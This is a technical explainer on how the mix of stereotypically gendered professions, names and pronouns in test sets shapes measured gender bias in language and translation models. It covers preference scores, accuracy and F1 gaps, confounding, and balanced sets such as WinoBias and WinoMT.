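# How the share of stereotypically gendered names and professions in test sentences affects measured gender bias

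## What a gender bias test contains and how its sentences are labelled

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model handles text about women and text about men. Language models learn to predict words by training on large collections of text, and in the process they learn which words tend to appear with "she" and which with "he". To measure the bias, researchers assemble a test set of sentences about people. Many of the sentences identify a person by a first name or profession that readers associate with one gender. The researchers run the model on all the sentences and summarize the results in one or two numbers.

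Bias scores depend on the test sentences as well as on the model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested BERT-large, a 2018 model, on the gender sentences of two English test sets, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Each test compares sentences that fit a stereotype with sentences that go against it, and a score of 50 means no preference. BERT-large scored 57.61 on CrowS-Pairs and 65.03 on StereoSet. The two sets contain different mixes of stereotypes. Sentences about roles and behaviours, the category that includes occupations, made up 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs and 22.0% of StereoSet; the rest concerned personality traits, attitudes or physical characteristics. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave the four categories equal weight, the scores became 64.52 and 65.95, which narrowed the gap from 7.4 points to 1.4.

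A test set's composition, meaning the share of each kind of sentence in it, explains only part of the disagreement between the two sets. ALBERT-large, a related model, scored 50.27 on one set and 62.24 on the other before the reweighting, and 51.69 and 60.99 after it, so most of its gap remained. Across all the models tested, the correlation between the two sets' rankings rose from 0.45 to 0.67. This is a clear improvement, but a good deal of disagreement remains and must come from something else, such as the wording of the sentences.

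### Three common tasks

In the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her," the word "her" refers to the doctor, and a reader works this out from the sense. A model that links "her" to the nurse has followed the stereotype instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built the WinoBias test set from sentences of this kind, with two professions and one pronoun in each. They count a system as biased if it finds the right person more often when the answer fits the stereotype than when it does not. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses such sentences to test Gemma-2-9B and other language models. A variant leaves the pronoun blank. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), a mechanic calls a customer to report a finished repair, and the model must choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic. The sentence doesn't indicate the mechanic's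 gender, so the test has no right answer and records which pronoun the model chooses.

Translation poses a similar problem, because English "doctor" leaves the gender open while Spanish requires "el doctor" or "la doctora". *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested translation systems on the doctor-and-nurse sentence and several thousand others. A correct Spanish version begins with "la doctora", because "her" shows that the doctor is a woman, so a system that writes "el doctor" gets the gender wrong. To score a translation, a program finds the word for "doctor" and identifies its gender from the article or the ending. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the program in 87% of cases on average, and with each other in 90%.

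Other tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, such as "The man is a plumber" and "The woman is a plumber". Much of this work used masked language models such as BERT, which learn by predicting hidden words in a sentence. If a tester hides the first word of a sentence about a hair stylist, the model returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. *UnMASKed* (Parra, 2024) added up the probabilities for "he", "him" and "his" and compared the total with that for "she", "her" and "hers".

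Scoring a whole sentence takes more steps. The program hides the first word, notes the probability that the model gives to the word that really stood there, puts it back, and goes on to the next. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the sentence's score:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | all the other words of s)

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared this pseudo-log-likelihood within each pair. Chat models predict each word only from the words before it, so testers usually take the probabilities in that order. Masked models are still used, particularly for search and classification. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) names ModernBERT and EuroBERT among the newer masked models.

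The preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability. Some scores, including the multilingual one introduced in *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (2022), instead measure how often the model prefers the masculine sentence. A score of 60 then means that the model leans towards men, whatever the profession, so it cannot be compared with a 60 on the stereotype scale.

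A preference score measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped option, not how strongly. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models on a range of social stereotypes, and they preferred the stereotyped option on 63% of the English items. Many of these preferences were weak, and when Kumar took their strength into account, the average score was only 0.536 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral.

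A model can score near 50 and still have strong preferences, because preferences in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In Kumar's Swahili items, the stereotyped option was preferred 51% of the time, but the scores of individual items in the translated languages were about as far from neutral as in English.

### How professions and names get their labels

To label a sentence stereotypical, a tester needs to know which gender is associated with the profession, and usually relies on labour statistics. According to Data USA's *Police officers* page, women made up 14.4% of US police officers in 2024, so a test based on these statistics treats "police officer" as stereotypically male. Zhao and colleagues labelled 40 professions this way using US figures for 2017, in which women made up 2% of carpenters, 14% of sheriffs, 90% of nurses and 95% of secretaries.

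That list labels a profession female if more than half of its workers are women and male if fewer than half are. Salespeople were 48% women and editors 52%, so "salesperson" gets the same male label as "carpenter", and "editor" the same female label as "secretary". Klein and colleagues use the same cutoff for Dutch professions, with 2024 figures from the Dutch statistics office. Two test sets can therefore each have equal numbers of male and female professions but differ in how lopsided the gender split within those professions is.

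Labels from labour statistics also assume that stereotypes follow employment. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) instead takes its professions from earlier studies of how strongly English speakers associate each job with men or women. Its reasoning is that a model learns from what people write, which may reflect their impressions more closely than official counts. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, give some reason to take this seriously. They asked the language model OLMo 3 for stories about workers of unstated gender. Before any fine-tuning, the model mostly made the workers women in some occupations that men dominate in the 2025 US statistics. Labels from those statistics would treat a woman in these occupations as counter-stereotypical, even though the model usually makes the worker a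 woman.

Sometimes the label is the researcher's judgement. Parra assigned a label to each of seven job categories, including male for health and wellbeing and female for art and design. BERT gave male pronouns the higher probability in art and design, so Parra recorded a non-stereotypical result. If Parra had labelled the category male, the same probabilities would have counted as stereotypical.

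BEC-Pro, the English and German test set introduced in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), takes its professions from US workforce statistics and translates them, so its German sentences carry labels based on US data. Stanovsky and colleagues likewise used US labels to judge translations into eight languages, including Spanish and Hebrew. Using US labels is harmless where the other country's workforce is similar, but the labels are wrong for any profession that is mostly female in one country and mostly male in the other.

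Nearly all of these tests cover only two genders. Gadhia and colleagues use two because the labour statistics have only two categories, and they acknowledge that gender identity is not binary. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* uses only "he" and "she" to test how far models have absorbed the norms of a two-gender system. Parra left out "they" after exploratory runs gave no consistent results.

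First names let a tester signal gender without stating it. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), only the name on a job applicant's résumé changes from one test to the next. Testers commonly label names using lists of popular names, which are based on birth records. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (2024) takes 100 female names, such as Mary and Patricia, and 100 male names, such as James and Michael, from the most popular US names of the last century. This method assumes that a name signals the same gender everywhere and in every generation, but Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Names also give clues to other traits, such as age and origin.

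When the sentences come from existing text, a program finds the gendered ones with a word list. The 2022 multilingual score searches English sentences for gendered nouns and common first names, then gives each sentence's translation the same label. This assumes that translation preserves the gender. *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead uses separate lists for each language. It leaves out first names, since a model may mistake a transliterated name for a similar-sounding word, and the German "sie", since it can mean "you" as well as "she". It also discards any sentence with more than one gendered word, such as one in which an actor falls in love with a queen. Each of these rules affects the mix of sentences in the test.

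### Four cells and matched pairs

A profession's label and the person's stated gender can combine in four ways, and each combination is called a cell. Klein and colleagues fill all four cells with short Dutch sentences, translated into English below.

| | Person is a man | Person is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male profession | The man is a director (stereotypical) | The woman is a director (anti-stereotypical) |
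| Stereotypically female profession | The man is a nurse (anti-stereotypical) | The woman is a nurse (stereotypical) |

A sentence is stereotypical when the person's gender matches the label of the profession or character trait, and anti-stereotypical when it contradicts that label. Pronouns, nouns such as "woman" and gendered first names can indicate the person's gender.

A matched pair is two sentences that differ only in the words that state gender, such as "The man is a director" and "The woman is a director". Yu and colleagues make other pairs by swapping "waitress" for "waiter" in sentences from TED talks. Any difference in probability within a pair must come from the gendered word. But part of the difference may reflect how common that word is, since a model may give "waiter" a higher probability than "waitress" in almost any sentence.

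A reported bias score depends on both the model's bias and the share of gendered words in the test set. For example, suppose a model always gives the sentence with "he" a higher probability than the one with "she", whatever the profession. The test has 100 matched pairs, 80 with a stereotypically male profession and 20 with a stereotypically female one. The model picks the stereotypical sentence in the 80 and the anti-stereotypical sentence in the 20, so its preference score is 80. With the shares reversed, the score is 20, and the model seems to resist stereotypes. With 50 of each, the score is 50, which means "no preference", even though the model always favours "he".

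All three versions of this imaginary test have as many masculine sentences as feminine ones, and as many stereotypical sentences as anti-stereotypical ones, so all three are balanced in the usual sense. However, they differ in their share of male professions, which those counts don't measure.

Real models are less extreme, but the choice of professions also affects their scores. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a test of gender and occupation stereotypes 100 times, each time with a random tenth of the occupations. Three models' scores varied so much that their ranges overlapped, and the models' ranking depended on which occupations were drawn.

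### Four views on composition

Researchers disagree about what the shares should be. Stanovsky and colleagues, for example, balanced their translation test between men and women, and between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles, so that a system could not score well just by defaulting to the more common case.

Others would keep the proportions found in ordinary text, arguing that a test should reflect the language a model will process. Those proportions are rarely even. In the sentences Yu and colleagues took from TED talks, 62.83% of the English ones and 48.92% of the German ones were masculine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) see the appeal of natural text but warn in their survey of test sets, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, that it carries its own social biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the model or the sentences. Stanovsky and colleagues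 wanted natural sentences added to their constructed ones.

Another remedy is to change the sentences rather than the shares of stereotypically gendered names and professions. If every comparison is a matched pair, or if the sentences contain no stereotypes, an uneven mixture should distort the measured bias less. Yu and colleagues compared matched pairs and also tried to remove sentences whose content points to one gender, such as one about a princess giving birth.

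Researchers can also keep an uneven test set and correct for the imbalance when they calculate the score. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar weighted each sentence by one divided by the number of sentences in its category, so every category counted equally. Sentences about roles and behaviours make up more than half of CrowS-Pairs, but with this weighting they counted for a quarter of the score.

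## How the shares enter the score

The shares in a test set act as weights, even if the tester didn't choose them. If a score is an average over all sentences, a kind of sentence that makes up two thirds of the set gets two thirds of the weight. This effect is easier to see in overall accuracy than in gaps between groups. Subtracting one group's result from another's often doesn't cancel the weights. The worked examples use invented models and round numbers so that the model can stay the same while the sentences change.

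### Overall accuracy

Suppose a translation model gives the person the right gender in 90% of stereotypical sentences and 60% of anti-stereotypical ones. If s is the share of stereotypical sentences in the test, then

accuracy = s × 90 + (1 − s) × 60

With equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, the model scores 75%. With two stereotypical sentences for every anti-stereotypical one, it scores 80%. Someone who saw the two scores in different papers could easily conclude that one model was better, even though the model is the same and only the mix of sentences differs.

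The gap between the two groups is 30 points in both tests. Each group's accuracy is calculated only from its own sentences, so the size of the group doesn't affect it. This is a good reason to report gaps as well as overall accuracy. However, the mix of sentences within a group can also differ between tests, which changes the gap.

### How one gap leaks into the other

Two gaps are standard in this field:

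ΔG = score on masculine sentences − score on feminine sentences

ΔS = score on stereotypical sentences − score on anti-stereotypical sentences

The definitions don't specify which score to subtract. Stanovsky and colleagues use the F1 score, explained below, for both gaps. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) uses F1 for ΔG but defines ΔS as a difference in accuracy. ΔS can therefore mean different quantities in different papers. The derivation starts with accuracy because it is simpler.

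Let p be the share of sentences with a stereotypically male profession, and suppose the tester assigns pronouns independently, so that "he" is as common with nurses as with carpenters. A masculine sentence is stereotypical when the profession is male, which happens in a share p of cases. A feminine sentence is stereotypical when the profession is female, in a share 1 − p. If the model's accuracy is a on stereotypical sentences and b on anti-stereotypical ones, then

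accuracy on masculine sentences = p × a + (1 − p) × b

accuracy on feminine sentences = (1 − p) × a + p × b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

ΔG = (2p − 1) × (a − b) = (2p − 1) × ΔS

The model with 90% accuracy on stereotypical roles and 60% on anti-stereotypical roles has a ΔS of 30. If two thirds of the professions in the test are stereotypically male, its accuracy is 80% on masculine sentences and 70% on feminine ones, so ΔG is 10. If only one third are, ΔG is −10, and the model appears to favour women. If half are, ΔG is zero. Yet the model's accuracy on each type of role is the same for men and women in all three tests.

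Balancing the test in the usual way doesn't prevent this. For example, a set of 120 sentences might have 80 with male professions and 40 with female ones, and use "he" in half of each group. It then has 60 masculine and 60 feminine sentences, and 60 stereotypical and 60 anti-stereotypical ones. The set passes both balance checks, but the model's ΔG is still 10.

The 10-point ΔG correctly describes the model's errors in text with this mix of professions, where the model gets more women wrong than men. It is misleading as evidence that the model prefers masculine forms in general, since a different choice of professions would reverse its sign.

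A gender gap can also affect the measured stereotype gap. Suppose another model is right for 85% of men and 65% of women, whatever the profession. It has a gender gap of 20 points and no stereotype gap. Suppose we test it on 120 sentences in which two thirds of the professions are male and three quarters of the pronouns are masculine. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) reports similar shares in natural English text.

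| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male profession | 60 (stereotypical) | 20 (anti-stereotypical) |
| Stereotypically female profession | 30 (anti-stereotypical) | 10 (stereotypical) |

Of the 70 stereotypical sentences, 60 are about men, so the model's accuracy on them is (60 × 85 + 10 × 65) / 70, or about 82%. Of the 50 anti-stereotypical sentences, 30 are about men, so the accuracy is (30 × 85 + 20 × 65) / 50, or 77%. ΔS is therefore about 5, even though the model ignores professions.

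The false ΔS arises when male professions outnumber female ones. Masculine sentences then tend to be stereotypical and feminine ones tend not to be, so comparing men with women partly compares stereotypical with anti-stereotypical sentences. A surplus of masculine pronouns is not enough to cause a false ΔS by itself. With 60 male and 60 female professions, and "he" in three quarters of the sentences for each group, men make up 75% of both the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical sentences, so it disappears.

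### Confounding and reversed signs

Statisticians call this confounding, where a comparison between two groups picks up the effect of another variable that is distributed differently between them. Strong enough confounding can produce Simpson's paradox, in which the combined result points the opposite way from the result in each part of the data. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) describes the paradox for health surveys, where one population can have a higher outcome at each value of a covariate but a lower outcome on average.

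The same can happen with gender gaps. Suppose a model does slightly better on women throughout:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stereotypical sentences | 88% | 92% |
| Accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences | 58% | 62% |

If two thirds of the professions are stereotypically male and pronouns are independent of profession, accuracy on men is (2 × 88 + 58) / 3, or 78%, and accuracy on women is (92 + 2 × 62) / 3, or 72%. ΔG is 6 points in favour of men, though the model is 4 points better on women in both rows. The stereotype gap adds 10 points to the true difference of −4.

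The same problem arises outside language, in predictive models for medicine and other fields. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups when the groups' data differ. In some cases, a confounder that is distributed differently across the groups explains the whole gap. The paper recommends stating assumptions about how the data arose and controlling for the confounder, instead of treating each gap as a fault in the model. In a gender bias test, the confounder is easy to observe because the tester has already labelled every profession.

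### Precision, recall and F1

F1 adds a separate problem, which arises even when professions aren't a factor. Suppose "masculine" is the class of interest and the model assigns a gender to each person.

- Precision is the share of people the model made masculine who really are men.
- Recall is the share of men whom the model made masculine.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

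In counts, the formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of men the model made masculine, FP the number of women it made masculine, and FN the number of men it failed to make masculine. Feminine F1 works the same way with the genders exchanged.

Suppose a model assigns the correct gender to 80% of men and 80% of women, and the other gender to the rest. With 100 men and 100 women, it makes 20 mistakes in each direction. With 300 men and 100 women, it makes 60 men feminine and 20 women masculine.

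| | 100 men, 100 women | 300 men, 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, men and women | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Precision, men and women | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.923 and 0.571 |
| F1, men and women | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.857 and 0.667 |
| ΔG from F1, in points | 0 | 19 |

The shares of men and women don't affect recall, which is calculated within each gender, but they do affect precision, which depends on both. In the uneven test, the model correctly labels 80 women as feminine but also gives that label to 60 men, while it correctly labels 240 men as masculine and gives that label to only 20 women. The gender gap is therefore 19 points, even though the model makes the same proportion of mistakes for men and women. With 100 men and 300 women, the gap would be −19 points.

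F1 can distort ΔS too. In the table of 120 sentences above, the stereotypical group has 60 men and 10 women, and the anti-stereotypical group has 30 men and 20 women. If a tester averages the masculine and feminine F1 within each group, a model that recognises 80% of the men and 80% of the women in each group gets 0.70 on stereotypical sentences and 0.79 on anti-stereotypical ones. ΔS is then about −9 points, so the model seems to resist stereotypes.

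In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) shows formally that some metrics depend on the number of examples in each class. He multiplies each class's number of examples by an arbitrary factor, keeps the proportion of each type of error within the class the same, and checks whether the metric changes. Accuracy, precision and F1 change, but the plain average of the classes' recalls does not. Opitz also found that researchers with classes of unequal size often choose an F1 average because they expect it to treat the classes equally, which it doesn't strictly do.

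The share of each class in a test can change which system scores higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers that flag rule-breaking answers from a language model. Classifier A catches 76% of violations and passes 85% of harmless answers; B catches 57% and passes 92%. On a test in which 8.3% of answers are violations, B has the higher F1. If half the answers were violations and these rates stayed the same, A would have the higher F1, at about 0.80 to B's 0.69.

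*Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) proposed reporting ΔR, the difference in recall between masculine and feminine sentences, because sentences about people of neutral gender can also distort an F1-based ΔG. Using recall removes the effect of class size but not the confounding with professions; the 10-point ΔG derived earlier was already a difference in recall.

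### A real classifier on three versions of one test

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, observed the effect of class shares in a real model. They trained a classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. The biographies come from the Bias in Bios dataset, in which about 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons are women. Orgad and Belinkov then tested the same classifier on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, one balanced by repeating biographies and the other by removing them.

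For each occupation, the men's score is subtracted from the women's, and this gap is correlated with the share of women in that occupation in the training data. A strong positive correlation means the classifier does relatively better on women in occupations where women are common.

| Gap between women and men in | Original test set | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
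| Recall | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

The recall result barely changes, but the precision result reverses, so a tester who reported only precision would draw opposite conclusions about the direction of the bias.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses. Because it associates nursing with women, it also mistakes 20 women and 5 men who are not nurses for nurses. In a test with 90 female and 10 male nurses, precision is 81 / 101, or 80%, for women and 7 / 12, or 58%, for men. In a test with 50 of each, it is 45 / 65, or 69%, for women and 35 / 40, or 88%, for men. The false alarms are the same in both tests, but they lower women's precision more in the second because it has fewer female nurses.

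Orgad and Belinkov also calculated sufficiency, which compares how far the classifier's predictions can be trusted for men and for women. It fell from 1.94 to 0.74 when the test set was balanced by repeating biographies, and rose to 9.15 when it was balanced by removing them. Test sets with equal shares can therefore give different scores if they are balanced in different ways.

Scores for other kinds of bias have the same weakness. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) examined a score for classifiers that detect toxic comments. The score for comments containing the word "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 when the test set had fewer comments of one type, so the same classifier looked less biased.

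### Preference scores

A preference score has no right answers, so precision and recall do not apply to it. Like accuracy, it is a weighted mean. *MASCRDM* (2026), a work on risks in training language models, still uses a single score for all pairs. If a test's N pairs fall into several kinds, with nₖ pairs of kind k and a score of sₖ on that kind alone, then

score = Σ (nₖ / N) × sₖ

Suppose a model prefers the stereotypical sentence in 70% of pairs about professions and 50% of pairs about personality. It would score 66% on a test with four profession pairs for every personality pair, and 54% on a test with four personality pairs for every profession pair.

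This score comes from CrowS-Pairs, which covers nine types of social bias in 1,508 sentence pairs. *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models* (2023) notes that nearly a third of the pairs concern race. A model's overall CrowS-Pairs score is therefore weak evidence about gender bias, and could improve without any change in it. The software described in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) reports the score for each category alongside the average, so readers can see the gender score separately.

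Within the gender pairs, the share of male professions matters too, as the earlier example of a model that always prefers "he" showed. The effect is smaller if the model only leans towards masculine sentences. Suppose it prefers the masculine sentence in 80% of pairs with a male profession and 60% of pairs with a female one. In the female professions it picks the stereotypical sentence only 40% of the time, so

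score = p × 80 + (1 − p) × 40

The score is 67 if two thirds of the professions are stereotypically male, 60 if half are, and 50 if a quarter are. Below a quarter, the model appears to prefer anti-stereotypical sentences. At an even split, the model's general lean toward men cancels out, because it raises the score for male professions as much as it lowers it for female ones. The remaining 10 points above 50 come from the model treating the two groups of professions differently.

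*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tests 16 stereotypes, such as that women are empathetic and men are leaders, in 30 European languages. Automatic translation and quality checks removed different sentences in each language, leaving between 1,120 and 3,360 per language. A simple average over sentences would therefore have weighted the stereotypes differently from one language to the next. To avoid this, *EuroGEST* calculates how strongly a model favours the masculine version for each stereotype separately. It averages these rates over seven feminine and seven masculine stereotypes to estimate how strongly the model favours the masculine version in general, and compares each stereotype's rate with that average. Its overall score divides the rate for masculine stereotypes by the rate for feminine ones.

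This keeps the number of sentences per stereotype from affecting the balance between stereotypes. A drawback of the division is that the same difference in rates produces a smaller ratio when the general lean is strong. For example, rates of 0.6 and 0.5 give a ratio of 1.20, while 0.9 and 0.8 give about 1.13.

### Which balance protects which score

Equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences keep class size from affecting an F1-based ΔG, but they don't correct for the mix of professions. If the numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences are also equal, overall accuracy is more stable. ΔG and ΔS can still affect each other, as they did in the set with 80 male and 40 female professions. The two gaps separate fully only if the four cells are also equal, meaning that half the professions are male and each group of professions has as many men as women.

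| Type of balance | Overall accuracy | ΔG and ΔS from accuracy | ΔG from F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal genders | Moves with the share of stereotypical sentences | Can leak into each other | Class size has no effect, but ΔS can leak in |
| Equal genders, and equal stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences | Steady, unless one group of professions is harder | Can leak into each other | Class size has no effect, but ΔS can leak in |
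| Four equal cells | Steady | Separate | Separate |

A stereotype preference score on matched pairs always satisfies the first two kinds of balance, because every pair contains one man and one woman. Canceling a general masculine lean also requires an even split between stereotypically male and female professions, and comparing the score with one from another test requires a fixed mix of topics.

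*The Gap on GAP* (2020) proposes correcting an uneven test set by weighting its sentences. A tester can instead publish the accuracy in each of the four cells. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of those four numbers, and the two accuracy gaps are differences between such averages, so readers can recalculate all three scores for any shares. They can also compare models cell by cell without choosing shares.

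*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) reports such figures for three English-to-Italian translation models. The figures measure how often each model gave the person the right gender in the doctor-and-nurse type of sentence from Stanovsky and colleagues' test.

| Model | Man, male profession | Woman, male profession | Man, female profession | Woman, female profession |
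|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.3% | 9.2% | 59.1% | 34.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4% | 24.2% | 70.4% | 62.5% |
| mBART | 92.2% | 35.9% | 71.9% | 61.0% |

All three models do better on men even in female professions, so no choice of shares would eliminate the masculine advantage, but the shares can change its size. The next table combines the four accuracies first with equal weights and then with the shares from the 120-sentence example (60, 20, 30 and 10 sentences).

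| Model | Accuracy, equal → uneven | ΔG, equal → uneven | ΔS, equal → uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 44.9 → 57.8 | 46.6 → 53.7 | 21.6 → 32.0 |
| NLLB-200 | 61.1 → 70.5 | 35.6 → 44.8 | 27.7 → 31.9 |
| mBART | 65.3 → 75.1 | 33.6 → 41.2 | 22.7 → 30.2 |

With uneven shares, every model scores as both more accurate and more biased. OPUS-MT's stereotype gap (ΔS) is 6 points smaller than NLLB-200's with equal cells, but the two gaps are the same with uneven cells. OPUS-MT has the largest gender gap of the three models, and more of that gap is counted in its ΔS.

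Splitting the sentences into four cells does not remove every effect of composition. A cell for male professions can hold mostly carpenters or mostly salespeople, and a model's accuracy may differ greatly between the two. Scores for small cells are also noisy. In the 120-sentence example, only ten sentences describe a woman in a female profession, so one mistake changes that cell's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

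## The view that test sets should hold equal shares

The main argument for equal shares is that they make the scores for every kind of sentence equally precise. In an uneven test, the smallest group has the noisiest score, and failures in that group barely affect the total.

Zhao and colleagues faced both problems with OntoNotes, annotated text that researchers used to train and test systems that link pronouns to people. Over 80% of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns are male. They wrote that testing only on documents that mention more women "would leave very few evaluation data points". They also warned that systems tend to neglect under-represented examples, because these "do not influence the overall accuracy as much".

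Suppose a system finds the right person for 95% of men and 50% of women. It scores 86% on a test with 800 men and 200 women, and 72.5% on a test with 500 of each. Reporting men and women separately would expose the failure in both tests, but the women's score has a margin of error of about 7 points with 200 women and about 4 with 500.

A balanced test can use natural text. Levy and colleagues, for example, released a balanced subset of their natural sentences. The three sets described next use sentences that researchers wrote for testing.

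### Building Winogender, WinoBias and WinoMT

A similar test set, Winogender, appeared at the same time as WinoBias, in a separate paper by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Winogender covers 60 occupations and has two sentences for each, which begin alike and end differently. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. In the other, "she was already dead", so "she" is the passenger. Each sentence is written with "she", "he" and "they", and each of these has a second version in which "someone" replaces the other person, here the passenger. This gives 720 sentences, 240 for each pronoun. Ten people judged every sentence, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended one.

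Every occupation appears equally often with each pronoun, so a system that ignored gender would treat the "he" and "she" versions alike. All three systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested treated some of them differently. A rule-based system gave different answers in 68% of the he–she pairs, a statistical system in 28% and a neural one in 13%. The rule-based system linked 72% of the male pronouns to the occupation, but 29% of the female ones. The mix of sentences can't explain this difference, because each "he" sentence has a matching "she" version.

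WinoBias uses 40 occupations, 20 of them mostly male in the US and 20 mostly female. Every sentence has a "he" version and a "she" version, and each occupation is the right answer equally often. This gives four equal groups, one for each pairing of pronoun and occupation type, so the gender gap and the stereotype gap don't distort each other. The 3,160 sentences are of two types. Type 1 requires knowledge of the world, such as who is likely to be overwhelmed with clients, while a reader can solve type 2 from the grammar. To pass, a system must show no stereotype gap on either type. Zhao and colleagues caution that a system can pass and still be biased, and Rudinger and colleagues say the same of Winogender.

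Stanovsky and colleagues combined Winogender and WinoBias to make WinoMT, their translation test. Of its 3,888 sentences, 1,826 are masculine, 1,822 are feminine and 240 are neutral, using "they". (Their figures for the two source sets add up to 1,822 masculine and 1,826 feminine, so they may have swapped the totals.) WinoMT has 1,584 stereotypical sentences, 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences and 720 with no stereotype label. Winogender also has 720 sentences, which suggests that these are the unlabelled ones and that the stereotype gap, ΔS, uses only the WinoBias sentences, while overall accuracy and the gender gap, ΔG, use both sources.

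All the sentences are in English and only the output language changes, so every target language gets the same shares. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) added Czech and Polish to the original eight target languages. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) used the set to test decoder-only models, the design behind most chat models. These newer models handled gender more accurately for men and for stereotypical roles, but were not generally more accurate on gender than older translation systems.

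### How balanced the sets are

Zhang and colleagues measured the balance of Winogender and WinoBias in their survey of test sets. They compared the shares in each set with a reference, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of group a in the test set and Q(a) is its share in the reference. D is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Winogender scored 0 when the reference was an equal third for each pronoun. WinoBias scored 0.1603 when the reference was the distribution of occupations in the US workforce. Each occupation makes up 2.5% of WinoBias, while teachers make up 6.9% of the reference.

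The two results are not comparable, because one concerns pronouns and the other occupations. WinoBias would also score about zero if measured against equal numbers of "he" and "she". Zhang and colleagues regard WinoBias's equal shares of occupations as a deliberate choice that suits controlled tests. They advise against using it to estimate how a model performs on the occupations found in ordinary text. They also warn that large language models may have seen both sets during training, which balancing the sets does not prevent.

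Newer tests use balanced occupation lists too. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 20 unfinished sentences such as "The nurse is a", ten with stereotypically female occupations and ten with stereotypically male ones. Each model completed every sentence 100 times. The score measures how far the split between male and female words is from even, so 0 is an even split and 0.5 means all the gendered words are of one gender.

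When the two halves were scored separately, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, scored 0.21 towards women in the female half and 0.29 towards men in the male half. About 71% of the gendered words in the female half were female, and about 79% in the male half were male. If both halves contained equally many gendered words, the combined total would be 54% male, and the model would seem almost neutral. A balanced list can therefore hide stereotypes if the tester reports only a total.

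Separate scores for male and female occupations also show where a model has changed. After Görge and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text edited to reduce gender bias, the score for male occupations fell to 0.03, while the score for female occupations rose slightly, to 0.24. But ten occupations is a small sample, and a different ten might give different scores, as happened in the redraws by Selvam and colleagues.

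### Models that make almost everyone masculine

One objection to balanced sets is that a very poor translation system can get an excellent ΔS. For example, a system might translate every person as masculine. In a set with four equal cells, half the people in both the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical sentences are men, so the system is right 50% of the time in each group and its ΔS is zero.

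Saunders and Byrne found nearly this result in their English-to-Spanish system. Its ΔS was only 2.0, but its accuracy was 49.6%, its ΔG was 36.7, and it produced 6.3 masculine translations for every feminine one.

A low ΔS can also make the worse of two systems look less biased. Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained two kinds of system on the same data. One shared a single network among all languages, and the other had separate components for each. These are their results for English to Spanish when the training data included Russian:

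| System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network | 44.8% | 43.4 | 6.8 |
| Separate components | 57.9% | 14.6 | 21.5 |

The shared network has a much smaller stereotype gap (ΔS), but it is less accurate and favours men far more. Costa-jussà and colleagues attribute the small gap to low accuracy on both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles. They also point out that a system can reach about 46% accuracy on WinoMT by nearly always choosing the same gender.

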